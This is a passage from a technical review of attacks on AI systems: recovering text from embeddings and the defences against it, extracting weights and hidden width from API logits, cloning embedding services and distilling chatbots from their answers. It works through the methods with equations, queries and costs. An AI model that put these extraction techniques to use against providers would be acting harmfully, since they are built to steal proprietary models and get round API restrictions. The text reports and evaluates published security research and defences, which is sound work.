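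Chen and colleagues tried much smaller budgets, from 1 to 12, and ALGEN's ROUGE-L fell to 11–13. They conclude that the defence fails because the attack keeps more than a quarter of its undefended score. But random vectors scored 12 on the same texts, so the attack did no better than chance. It is unclear whether the protected vectors are still useful. Chen and colleagues report that vectors with a budget of 12 worked almost as well as unprotected ones for classifying texts, which is surprising if they contained so little information. They measured usefulness by classification, so the result doesn't show whether search would still work.

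### Secret rotations

An operator can also hide vectors without losing any search quality. The operator chooses a secret rotation matrix R and multiplies every document and query vector by it. Because RᵀR is the identity matrix, all dot products stay the same:

(Rq)·(Rp) = qᵀRᵀRp = q·p

Lengths and angles don't change either, so the database returns the same results. In the two-dimensional example from the start, a quarter turn moves the query from (0.8, 0.6) to (−0.6, 0.8) and document A from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Their similarity is still 0.8. A decoder trained on the original encoder would produce nonsense, since every vector has moved.

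The weakness is that the same rotation applies to every vector. An attacker who knows the text of document A can embed it, get (1, 0), and compare this with the stored (0, 1). Assuming a pure rotation, this single pair reveals the quarter turn, and the attacker can reverse it for the whole database. In d dimensions, the attacker puts the original vectors of d known texts in the rows of a matrix X and the stored versions in the rows of Y. Then Y = XRᵀ, and if the vectors in X are linearly independent,

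Rᵀ = X⁻¹Y

For text-embedding-3-small, this takes 1,536 pairs. Fewer pairs still reveal how R acts on the part of the space they cover. An attacker could get pairs from press releases or other public documents in the collection. An attacker who can add documents can also plant known texts and find their vectors in the stolen copy.

ALGEN doesn't have to recover R, because it can directly learn a map from the protected vectors to the attacker's own space. Chen and colleagues tested it against a secret shuffle of the coordinates, which is a special case of a distance-preserving transformation. On ada-002 vectors, the shuffle lowered ROUGE-L only from 38 to 34, and WET, which applies a secret linear transformation as a watermark, lowered it to 32. It is unclear why the shuffle lowered the text score, because a fixed shuffle should not affect a least-squares fit and the alignment was as close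 as before.

An attacker without pairs has a harder problem, but the vec2vec results suggest that it may be solvable. Undoing a rotation should be easier than translating between two different encoders, because a rotation exactly preserves the distances and angles between vectors. A rotation therefore mainly protects against someone who steals the vectors, knows none of the texts and lacks the skill or data to align the two spaces.

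*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) mentions a weaker version of this idea, in which the user multiplies all vectors by the same secret number. If the encoder normally produces vectors of length 1, an attacker can undo the multiplication by scaling each stolen vector back to that length.

### Shorter vectors

Operators can store fewer coordinates per document, and some encoders are trained to put the most important information in the first coordinates. Shortening vectors saves space and discards some detail. But 256 16-bit numbers still hold 4,096 bits, so limited capacity alone would not prevent an attacker from recovering a short text. The attacker can also train on vectors shortened in the same way.

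Comparisons between encoders don't establish how much protection shorter vectors give. In Elaasar and Lopes's tests, text-embedding-3-small had the most dimensions and the highest exact-match rates. But on paraphrased instructions, GTR-base, with 768 dimensions, had a higher BLEU than mistral-embed, with 1,024. The encoders differ in too many other ways to show that dimension caused these results. Isolating its effect would require shortening one encoder's vectors, retraining the attack at each length and measuring search quality alongside it. Elaasar and Lopes recommend testing within one model but did not do it, so they did not measure the trade-off between privacy and search quality.

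### Searching encrypted vectors

Disk encryption protects stored vectors if a drive is stolen, but not from a dishonest host, because the database normally has to decrypt the vectors to compare them. Homomorphic encryption avoids this by letting a server add and multiply encrypted numbers and return a result that only the key holder can read. A dot product uses only addition and multiplication, so the server can score documents without decrypting the query or the vectors.

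Searching encrypted vectors can preserve the ranking apart from rounding errors, and without the key an inversion model has no readable vectors to invert. The drawback is that an exact search of 8.8 million documents, each stored as a 768-dimensional vector, involves about 6.8 billion multiplications, and each is far slower on encrypted numbers than on ordinary ones. The server also can't read the scores to sort them, so it must either do more encrypted computation to find the best ones or send all the scores back to the user.

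Searching only part of the collection reduces computation but can reveal which part a query concerns. Encryption also doesn't help once an attacker has taken over the user's software, which holds the key. These limits make encrypted search most practical for small collections of very sensitive documents.

### Controlling access

The protections that keep search fast either fail against an adaptive attacker or have not been tested against one, so security depends mostly on limiting who can obtain the vectors. Morris and colleagues advise taking the same precautions with embeddings as with the original text. Zhang and colleagues go further and say operators should treat any leak of embeddings as a leak of the documents.

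An operator can give the vector database the same permissions as the document store and delete a document's vectors along with the document. Elaasar and Lopes also recommend access controls and retention periods that match the sensitivity of the source text. The search interface can return passages and scores without the vectors, which most users don't need. These measures don't reduce search quality for people with permission to search.

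Keeping the encoder private also helps, because most attacks need to query it. An outsider would be unable to use ZSInvert or Zero2Text without making a close enough copy of the encoder from its outputs. Limiting the query rate slows those two attacks but doesn't protect against a decoder the attacker has already trained.

Access controls don't stop an insider who is allowed to read the database, or an attacker using stolen credentials. A company could limit the damage by giving each customer a separate index and applying a different secret rotation to each customer's vectors, so that knowing some of one customer's texts would not help an attacker read another's.

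## Recovering hidden layers and embedding models from API outputs

Keeping an encoder private protects stored vectors only if nobody can rebuild the encoder from its outputs. An attacker can recover every parameter of the simplest models exactly, but researchers have recovered only the last layer of large language models. Embedding models are more exposed because their APIs return the complete output, which a customer can use to train a close copy for a few hundred dollars.

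### Solving for the weights

Logistic regression is a simple classifier with one weight for each of its d input features, plus a single number called the bias. For an input x it returns the probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

which rearranges to

log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The attacker chose x and can calculate the left-hand side from the model's answer, so each query gives one linear equation in the d + 1 unknowns. With d + 1 queries, the attacker can solve for all the unknowns if no equation follows from the others. Suppose a model has one feature and returns 0.27 for x = 0 and 0.73 for x = 1. The left-hand sides are about −1 and 1, so b is about −1 and w is about 2.

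Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used this method on models trained on public datasets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. They also extracted models that they had trained through their own accounts on Amazon's prediction service, in one case with 650 queries in 70 seconds. Extraction is still possible when an API returns only the predicted category, but their attacks then needed up to 100 times as many queries.

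A network with a hidden layer is harder to recover because its equations are no longer linear. The attacker has to guess the weights and adjust them to match the outputs, and this search can settle on weights that fit imperfectly. For a network with 20 hidden neurons and 2,225 unknowns, Tramèr and colleagues reached 98.7% agreement with the original on test inputs using 2,225 queries, and 99.96% using 11,125.

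Later attacks recovered the weights of small networks by measuring how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons why this doesn't work on large language models. These models take whole tokens as input, which can't change by a tiny amount. They are also orders of magnitude larger and contain components that these attacks can't handle, such as attention. Their APIs also round the outputs.

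### The last layer of a language model

The last step of a language model is much simpler than the rest. After processing a prompt, the model has a hidden vector h of d numbers, where d is called the model's width. It multiplies h by a matrix W, which has one row for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary, to produce the logits:

z = Wh

A large model might have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens but a hidden width of only 4,096. Each of its logit vectors then contains 100,000 numbers, but the vectors can vary in at most 4,096 independent directions.

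Suppose a model has four tokens and a width of 2, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). One prompt produces the hidden vector h₁ = (1, 2) and another produces h₂ = (3, 1). Their logits are

z₁ = Wh₁ = (1, 2, 3, 0)
z₂ = Wh₂ = (3, 1, 4, 5)

If a third prompt produces h₃ = 2h₁ + h₂ = (5, 5), its logits are

z₃ = Wh₃ = (5, 5, 10, 5) = 2z₁ + z₂

Every hidden vector of width 2 is a combination of h₁ and h₂, so neither the third response nor any later one adds a new direction. An attacker who sees only the logits can therefore work out that the width is 2.

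For a real model, the attacker collects the logits from n prompts, with n larger than d, and puts them in the columns of a matrix Q. If H is the matrix of hidden vectors, then Q = WH, so the rank of Q (the number of independent directions among its columns) can't exceed d. The singular value decomposition of Q is UΣTᵀ, where U and T contain perpendicular directions and Σ contains the singular values, which measure how much of Q lies along each direction. In the example, the singular values are about 15.1, 3.3 and 0. Two of them are nonzero, so the width is 2.

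Rounding errors make the later singular values tiny instead of zero, so the attacker looks for the sharpest drop in their sizes. Carlini and colleagues found the hidden width to within one or two dimensions for five of six open models. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions. The attack found 757 because the model effectively uses only that many.

The same calculation recovers W, up to an unknown transformation. Keeping only the d significant directions,

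UΣ = QT = W(HT) = WG

where G = HT is a d × d matrix. The attacker can calculate UΣ but doesn't know G. More queries can't resolve this, because Wh = (WG)(G⁻¹h) for any invertible G. In the example, doubling the first column of W and halving the first number in every hidden vector would leave all the logits unchanged.

### Getting logits from a restricted interface

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned all the logits. OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a logit bias, a number between −100 and 100, to the logits of up to 300 tokens, for example to stop the model from using a certain word.

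An attacker could combine the two features. Adding a large bias B to four tokens pushes them into the top five, next to the token R that was already the most likely. If yᵢ and y_R are the log probabilities that come back, then

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

Each query gives four such differences, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt. The attacker then restates the differences relative to the same token for every prompt. This amounts to subtracting that token's row from every row of W, so the rank still can't exceed d. Finding the width takes much less work than recovering the layer because it requires only slightly more than d tokens.

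Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. They also had to account for randomness in OpenAI's API, which could return slightly different probabilities for the same query, perhaps because several copies of the model were running on different hardware. They left the two most likely tokens unbiased in every query and used the gap between them to tell which version had answered.

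The attack also works if the API accepts biases but returns only the chosen token. The attacker raises the bias on a token until the model outputs it, and the bias at that point equals the gap between that token's logit and the highest logit. The best version tested by Carlini and colleagues adjusts the biases on many tokens at once. It took 3.7 queries per logit and was less precise than the attack using log probabilities, which took 0.25.

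### What the attacks recovered from OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission. Costs in the table are in US dollars, and "est." marks the estimated cost of an attack they did not carry out.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ada | 1,024 | 1 | 4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | 2 | 12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 2 | 12 (est.) |
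| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | 200 | 2,000 (est.) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | 800 | 8,000 (est.) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo. The paper's main text says that the full attack, which recovers W, worked on all five models, but its table of results marks the last three as not attempted, to protect the weights. The typical error in a recovered weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage, after the researchers used the true weights to find the best G. For comparison, a random matrix was off by about 0.02 in their tests on open models.

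Finlayson and colleagues estimated that gpt-3.5-turbo has a hidden width of 4,096, but the figure is partly a guess. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 responses from a slightly later version of the model, and the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th. They chose 4,096 because developers traditionally use powers of two and faulty responses would only raise the measurement. This argument is plausible but not conclusive, since babbage-002's confirmed width of 1,536 isn't a power of two.

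The last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, an open model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, it contains about 131 million of the 7 billion parameters, or less than 2%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, because those layers aren't linear. They also saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. The width is only a rough guide to a model's overall size. According to Finlayson and colleagues, most known models with a width of 4,096 have about 7 billion parameters, but a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, could have many more.

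Customers may have more use for this information than competitors do. Finlayson and colleagues found that the set of directions available to a model's logits differs even between successive training checkpoints, so a customer could detect an unannounced update by checking whether the set has changed. If the logits change but the set stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers.

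### How providers changed their interfaces

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues reported the attack to them. The paper says only that the changes prevent the attack or make it more expensive. The defenses it suggests include removing logit bias, replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, and refusing requests that combine logit bias with log probabilities. OpenAI had already made a similar change in 2023, when it stopped giving customers log probabilities for the tokens in their own prompts.

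Separating the two features makes the attack roughly ten times as expensive. Finlayson and colleagues thought that OpenAI was relying on this extra cost, and warned that the protection might not last. Once someone has collected d independent responses from a model, the first d logits of any new response determine the rest. In the four-token example, a response that starts with 4 and 3 must be z₁ + z₂, so the other two logits are 7 and 5. One person could therefore pay to collect the d responses and publish them for everyone else to use. Removing logit bias would be more effective, since Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it, but customers would lose a useful feature.

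Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models still return log probabilities for the top 20 tokens, according to *What do your logits know?* (2026). Users' reports of errors from the GPT-5 series suggest that availability depends on the model. Twenty values are far fewer than the thousands of dimensions in a large model. Without logit bias, the attacker also can't choose which tokens appear, and would have to find many prompts whose top-20 lists overlap. But the 20 values can still reveal attributes represented in a model's hidden states. In the same paper, simple classifiers trained on them to infer such attributes beat chance with as few as 100 examples.

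A company that hosts its own private model may expose more logits than OpenAI does. vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, can return any number of logits, so the operator has to set the limit.

### What rounding gives away

In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) show that the computer's rounding lets an attacker learn the actual values of logits through an interface that accepts biases and returns only tokens. Attackers were previously thought to be able to learn only the differences between logits, because adding the same number to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the winning token.

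Computers store large numbers less precisely than small ones, which can let an attacker distinguish two models even when the difference between two tokens' logits is the same in both. A machine that keeps three digits, for example, can store 9.04 but has to round 10.04 to 10.0. Suppose tokens A and B have logits of 9 and 8 in one model, and 8 and 7 in another. The attacker adds 1 to A's logit and 2.04 to B's. In the first model, the sums are 10 and 10.04, which rounds to 10.0, so the tokens tie, and A ranks first if the software's tie-breaking rule favours it. In the second model, the sums are 9 and 9.04, so B ranks first.

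Real computers use binary and much finer steps, but the principle is the same. If the attacker knows roughly what range the logits are in, Chen and Gong's method finds two exact logits in at most 52 queries. Without a range calibrated for that model, the method has to search. On the small open model Qwen3-0.6B, a search over two ranges succeeded on all 128 prompts with each of three serving programs and took about 118 queries per prompt.

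They then recovered the whole last layer of a toy model from its tokens alone, again up to an unknown G. The model has a vocabulary of 512 tokens and a width of 64, so the layer has 32,768 weights. The attack used about 14,300 token choices per prompt and needed at least 72 prompts to find the width. Nearly all of these choices were spent on finding the ordinary differences between logits. At the same rate, one prompt on a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take about 2.7 million choices.

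All these tests ran on the researchers' own servers under fixed conditions. When the server processed four prompts at once instead of one, the recovered logits changed slightly for 15 of 16 prompts. A busy commercial service may vary this number constantly, which would make exact recovery harder. The extra information also has limited value to someone copying the model, because shifting all the logits by the same amount doesn't affect the model's probabilities. Providers can remove the leak by subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding the customer's biases. In Chen and Gong's controlled tests, this hid every difference between models whose logits differed only by such a shift.

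### From a stolen layer to a clone

An attacker could also put the recovered layer in a new model and train the other layers to copy the original. In *Clone What You Can’t Steal*, Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues (2025) tried this on distilGPT-2, a small open model with six layers. They estimated W from the model's logits, kept it fixed in a new model, and trained the earlier layers to match the original's outputs.

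Their loss function for each prompt was

L = τ² KL(s_T ‖ s_S) + 0.1 CE(z_S, y)

Here s_T and s_S are the token probabilities of the original model and the copy. Dividing the logits by a temperature τ before computing these probabilities gives unlikely tokens more weight. The KL divergence measures how far the copy's probabilities are from the original's. The second term, the cross-entropy CE, is small when the copy gives a high probability to the token y that came next in the training text. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) points out that full probabilities give a copier much more to learn from than text alone, and proposes altering the logits before the API returns them.

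The six-layer copy's perplexity was only 7.3% higher than the original's, and the average cosine similarity between the two models' hidden states was 0.98. But the original predicted the test text very badly, with a perplexity of 1,826, whereas GPT-2 averaged 28 on the genuine passages in Qian's poisoning study. The close match therefore doesn't show that the method could clone a useful model.

The attack also assumes that the API returns at least d + 1 exact logits per response, where d is the model's width. For a model with a width of 768, that means 769 logits, so the attack won't work on an API that returns only 20. Gharami and colleagues argue that attackers can realistically get logits because Carlini and colleagues obtained them from commercial APIs, but the attack by Carlini and colleagues depended on features that OpenAI and Google have since restricted. An attacker who trains on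 text answers instead doesn't need logits.

### Copying an embedding service

Embedding services can't hide their outputs in this way, because customers pay for the vectors. The attacker sends texts to the API, saves the vectors and trains another encoder (the student) to produce the same vectors. Earlier researchers had copied image encoders and some text encoders, but the work on text assumed that the attacker knew the original encoder's design and training data.

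Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024), in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, dropped that assumption and copied two commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0. Their students started from BERT base and BERT large, which anyone can download. BERT's vectors are often shorter than the originals, so the researchers added a final linear layer to convert them to the right length. They trained the students to minimise

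L = −(1/n) × Σ cos(tᵢ, sᵢ)

where tᵢ is the vector that the API returned for text i and sᵢ is the student's vector for the same text. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when every pair points in the same direction. A more elaborate loss, which also pushed the vectors of different texts apart, did worse at both settings they tried.

The training data consisted of 8.7 million queries and passages from MS MARCO. Tamber and colleagues estimate that the vectors, including those set aside for validation, cost $88 from OpenAI or $68 from Cohere. Training the larger student took 268 hours on one rented GPU and cost about $198, bringing the total to less than $300.

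They measured search quality by nDCG@10, a score of up to 100 that rises when more relevant documents appear in the top ten results and when they rank higher. The table shows the average scores when one model encoded both the queries and the documents. BEIR is a collection of search tasks on many subjects.

| Encoder | MS MARCO passages | BEIR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cohere, original | 71.1 | 52.8 |
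| Copy, BERT base | 71.4 | 45.9 |
| Copy, BERT large | 71.8 | 47.1 |
| OpenAI, original | 71.7 | 52.5 |
| Copy, BERT base | 68.6 | 43.5 |
| Copy, BERT large | 68.8 | 46.7 |

The copies nearly matched or slightly beat the originals on the kind of text the copies had been trained on. On BEIR, the larger copies kept 89% of the originals' scores. The losses varied by subject. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the larger Cohere copy scored 70.7 and the original 89.0, but the gap was less than five points on questions from the website Quora. More varied training texts might close some of these gaps.

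Far fewer queries can produce a usable copy. With 100,000 pairs, which would cost less than a dollar at the same prices, the smaller Cohere copy scored 67.5 on MS MARCO and the OpenAI copy scored 59.4. Cohere's model was probably easier to copy because it seems to be based on BERT too. Tamber and colleagues inferred this from Cohere's published tokenizer, the model's input limit and the length of its vectors.

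These scores measure accuracy, but two encoders could score equally well while placing texts in completely different positions. A better test of fidelity uses the copy to encode the queries and the original to encode the documents, which works only if the two sets of vectors line up. The larger Cohere copy scored 51.9 on BEIR in this test, almost as high as the original, and the OpenAI copy scored 47.4. A customer could therefore pay once to encode a collection and use the copy for all later queries.

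People can also get a good encoder cheaply without copying a commercial one. Tamber and colleagues cite a model that other researchers trained from BERT base, which scored 55.1 on a standard set of search tasks, compared with 55.0 for Cohere's model and 55.4 for OpenAI's. For someone who only wants good search results, an open model of that quality is a better choice than a copy that loses a tenth of its score on unfamiliar subjects.

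The copy is more useful to someone who wants to create planted passages for a system that uses the original model. Like Li and colleagues, Tamber and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it, so neither study shows how often passages created using such a copy would also rank highly when the system uses the original.

Tamber and colleagues recommend that providers build their encoders on models that outsiders can't easily guess, and avoid publishing details such as the tokenizer. They also point out that Cohere had released its vectors for MS MARCO and BEIR for researchers, and that a copier can use these as free training data. Withholding these details would make copying harder, but the OpenAI results show that a student built on a different kind of model can still come close to the original. Providers can also hide a watermark in the vectors, which may help them prove that a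 model was copied but doesn't prevent copying.

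## Copying a model's behaviour by training on its answers

A provider can hide a model's logits and hidden layers, but it has to give customers written answers, and a competitor can train a copy on those answers. This is a form of distillation, in which researchers call the original model the teacher and the copy the student.

### From questions to a trained student

Zhao and colleagues divide the procedure into choosing queries, collecting the answers and training the student. The copier sends a broad mix of questions to train a general assistant, or programming tasks to train a coding model. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that developers can target particular skills through their choice and number of prompts. The copier saves each prompt with its answer and usually removes duplicates, refusals and obviously wrong answers.

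Supervised fine-tuning then adjusts the student to make the teacher's answers more probable. If xᵢ is a prompt and yᵢ,ⱼ is token j of the teacher's answer to it, the loss is

L = −Σᵢ Σⱼ log P(yᵢ,ⱼ | xᵢ, yᵢ,₁, …, yᵢ,ⱼ₋₁)

where P is the student's probability for the token, given the prompt and the earlier part of the answer. Suppose the teacher's answer has three tokens and the student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. Their product is 0.1, so the loss is −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the loss falls to about 0.43. This is the same loss that developers use to train language models on ordinary text, so a copier needs no special software.

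The copier can also use the teacher as a grader. The student writes several answers to the same question, the teacher scores them, and training makes answers with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely. If three answers score 3, 6 and 9, the average is 6, so training discourages the first, leaves the second alone and encourages the third. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own attempts. The copier needs only the scores, so hiding the teacher's reasoning does little to prevent this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that outside labs have used its Claude models to produce training examples for both methods and to judge the quality of answers.

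### What the text leaves out

A copier with access to full probabilities can match them directly. At one position in an answer, let pₖ be the teacher's probability for token k and qₖ the student's. The loss for matching all the probabilities is

−Σₖ pₖ log qₖ

A copier who sees only text observes a single token k and uses the loss −log qₖ. If the teacher samples its tokens from p, token k appears with probability pₖ, so the average loss is also −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ. With unlimited data, both methods therefore produce a student with q = p.

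Copying a model from sampled answers takes more data than copying it from full probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.4. One response with full probabilities shows this exactly. A copier who estimates it by asking the same question n times has a typical error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / n), and needs about 96 answers to reduce that to 0.05. If the API always returns the most likely token, repeating the question never reveals the alternatives.

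In practice, a student can be useful without exact probabilities. In *“Yes, My LoRD.” Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Llama3-8B on answers from GPT-3.5-turbo. With 64 queries, the student scored 76.0% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, when it learned from text, and 75.9% when it learned from the probabilities that the API returned. However, PIQA questions have only two possible answers, so the test left little room for the extra information to help.

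### Nonsense queries and imitation chatbots

Krishna and colleagues showed in 2020 that the queries can be nonsense. They used random sequences of words to copy classifiers and question-answering systems of the kind developers might build from BERT. They adapted the sequences to the task, for example by taking a question's words from the random "passage" that accompanied it. With a few hundred dollars' worth of queries, they made copies that performed only slightly worse than the originals on several tasks.

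The copies worked because the attacker also started from a pretrained model such as BERT. That model already represented English well, so it only had to learn from the answers how the original had adapted those representations to one task. Copies made from a model without this pretraining were much worse. Nonsense queries would be far less useful for copying a chatbot, since a reply to gibberish is more likely to be a request for clarification than a demonstration of a skill.

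By 2023 many developers were fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some claimed to have nearly matched it. Gudibande and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on between 0.3 and 150 million tokens of imitation data. Crowd workers rated the results as competitive with ChatGPT, but targeted tests showed that the imitation models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training data didn't cover well. They had learned its confident, well-organised style without its factual accuracy.

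The loss function helps explain this. If the teacher answers a question about an obscure battle with the correct date, the student learns to make that date more probable after that question. It also learns that a good answer contains a date, so it may invent one when asked about another battle whose date it hasn't learned. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a better base model would help more than additional imitation data of the same kind.

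### What reasoning traces changed

A reasoning trace shows the student how to reach an answer. If the teacher answers "What is 17 × 24?" with only "408", the student can do little except memorise it. A trace that calculates 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then 340 + 68 = 408 demonstrates a method that works for other numbers. Each step is also easier to predict than the final answer alone.

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 model describes fine-tuning smaller open models, without reinforcement learning, on about 800,000 examples generated with R1, most of them reasoning traces. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics contest. The same base model solved 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained it directly with large-scale reinforcement learning. DeepSeek was copying its own model, so it had the full traces and did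 not need to evade anyone's restrictions.

This is consistent with Gudibande and colleagues, who found weak transfer on tasks that the imitation data didn't cover. DeepSeek's data included a lot of mathematics, which was also one of the main tests. A program can also check the answers to contest problems, so a copier can discard the traces that end in a wrong answer. The student may have needed less new knowledge than a chatbot does, since the base model had already learned the mathematics and had to learn how to use it over many steps.

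Training on long traces takes a lot of computation, and students that learn from them tend to write long traces themselves, so they also use more computation when they answer. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026), in *Compress-Distill*, collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two open teachers and had other models shorten them to 9–21% of their original length. Training on the shortened traces was 2 to 7.6 times as fast, and the students' outputs were 3 to 19 times shorter.

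### LoRD: rewarding the student's better attempt

Liang and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning is a poor match for modern chatbots, because developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning on people's preferences between answers. Their method, Locality Reinforced Distillation (LoRD), imitates this process without needing people or a grader. It uses the teacher's answer to decide which of two answers written by the student is better:

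1. The copier asks the teacher a question and saves its answer, y_T.
2. The student writes two answers of its own.
3. Training updates the student, and the copier checks how the update changed the probability of each of these two answers.
4. The answer whose probability rose more becomes the positive example, y⁺, and the other becomes the negative example, y⁻.
5. The next update makes y⁺ and y_T more likely relative to y⁻.

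Suppose the teacher translates a sentence as "The meeting was put off until Friday." The student's attempts are "The meeting was postponed to Friday" and "The meeting took place on Friday". An update towards the teacher's wording might raise the probability of the first attempt from 2% to 5% and that of the second from 4% to 4.5%. LoRD then treats the first as the better answer, although it shares few of the teacher's words. If neither attempt meets the preset thresholds, LoRD uses the teacher's own answer as y⁺ instead.

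Before a final rescaling, the loss for one question is

L = log[P(y⁻) / P(y⁺)] + clip(log[P(y⁻) / P(y_T)])

The first term falls as the student becomes more likely to produce its better attempt relative to its worse one. The second falls as the teacher's answer becomes more likely relative to that worse attempt, and the clip function limits how much this term can change the student at once. Without the second term, the student would mostly be supplying its own reward, with almost no guidance from the teacher.

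Liang and colleagues claim that, in theory, LoRD needs far fewer queries than supervised fine-tuning because the student explores alternative answers itself. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^N possible prompts of N tokens and V^M possible answers of M tokens. They estimate that supervised fine-tuning needs on the order of V^N × V^M queries to cover every combination, while LoRD needs V^N × C, where C is a constant that depends on the student.

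The formula isn't a useful guide to how many queries an attack needs in practice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and prompts of only ten tokens, V^N alone is 10⁵⁰, so neither method could try every possible prompt. They don't need to, because a pretrained student generalises from a small sample. In the main experiments both methods used the same small number of queries, so their results can be compared directly. The table gives BLEU scores for translation into English and accuracy for the two question-answering tests, all out of 100.

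| Task | Queries | Teacher | Student before | Supervised fine-tuning | LoRD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Czech translation | 16 | 31.3 | 10.5 | 24.5 | 24.9 |
| German translation | 16 | 37.7 | 13.0 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| Finnish translation | 16 | 25.2 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 19.6 |
| PIQA | 64 | 82.8 | 62.2 | 76.0 | 78.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 64 | 41.4 | 39.1 | 38.1 | 40.8 |

LoRD scored higher than supervised fine-tuning in every row, but most of the improvement came from training on the teacher's answers, whichever method was used. On Czech, supervised fine-tuning closed 67% of the gap to the teacher and LoRD closed 69%. Several of the differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. These results support a modest advantage for LoRD at a fixed number of queries, particularly on Finnish and PIQA, but they don't measure how many queries it saves.

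Sixteen sentences are too few to learn Czech from, so the student, Llama3-8B, must already have been fairly good at Czech, and it probably learned from the examples what kind of output the task required. Liang and colleagues found that additional queries brought only slight improvements.

They present the experiment as a small model copying one with 175 billion parameters, more than 20 times its size. The 175 billion figure is doubtful, because Finlayson and colleagues' estimate of GPT-3.5-turbo's width suggests a much smaller model, though it doesn't rule out a large one. If the two models were about the same size, the results are weak evidence of how well a small model can copy a much larger one.

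### What the exact trace adds

Most providers now hide their models' full reasoning, so it matters how much a copier loses by training on summaries instead. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes an internal study of this question. OpenAI trained two versions of the same pretrained student. One learned from what users normally see: the teacher model's final answers, summaries of its reasoning and its interactions with software tools. The other had access to the teacher's exact reasoning traces.

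According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the training tasks covered programming and defensive cybersecurity. After supervised fine-tuning, the student with the exact traces usually did better on cybersecurity tests. OpenAI then trained both students further with reinforcement learning, after which the student with the exact traces was ahead only at the largest amount of computation tested. With less computation, the other student did better. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* likewise reports that the advantage persisted with more computation for each answer.

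The length of the traces could explain this pattern. A student trained to reason at length may run out of its allowance before it reaches an answer, while a student trained on summaries reaches one sooner. Griot and colleagues' students also wrote much less after training on shortened traces. With a large allowance, a student can finish the longer reasoning and benefit from it. This would be easy to test by shortening the exact traces and repeating the comparison.

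OpenAI takes the results as evidence that protecting reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber capabilities. The results support this for a copier who wants the strongest possible model and has the computing power to run it at length. For someone with less computing power, the visible outputs were the better training material in this study. The comparison measures only what the exact traces add. Both students might have learned a lot from the visible answers, so a small difference between them would not mean that little had transferred. OpenAI ran the study itself, and no outside group has replicated it.

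### Dangerous skills from harmless data

Anthropic says that refusing dangerous questions isn't enough to prevent dangerous copies of a model. In its own research, it found that a model distilled from a frontier model can help someone achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even if the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. It also reports large gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than real copiers have collected.

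The claim is plausible because many dangerous tasks depend on ordinary skills. To find a security flaw, a model must follow a program's logic, keep track of details and test its guesses, and it can learn these skills from harmless debugging. The student may have already learned the relevant facts in pretraining but be unable to apply them over a long task. OpenAI gives a similar reason for its study, which is that benign coding and defensive security work may teach skills that are also useful for attacks.

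Anthropic's report gives no figures for this finding and doesn't describe the models, the training data or the tests. Nobody else can therefore tell whether "little" means a few dangerous exchanges among millions or none at all, or how large the gain was. No outside group has replicated the finding, and both companies have a commercial interest in restrictions on copying. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, accepts that distillation is a serious problem but thinks it's unclear how much capability it transfers.

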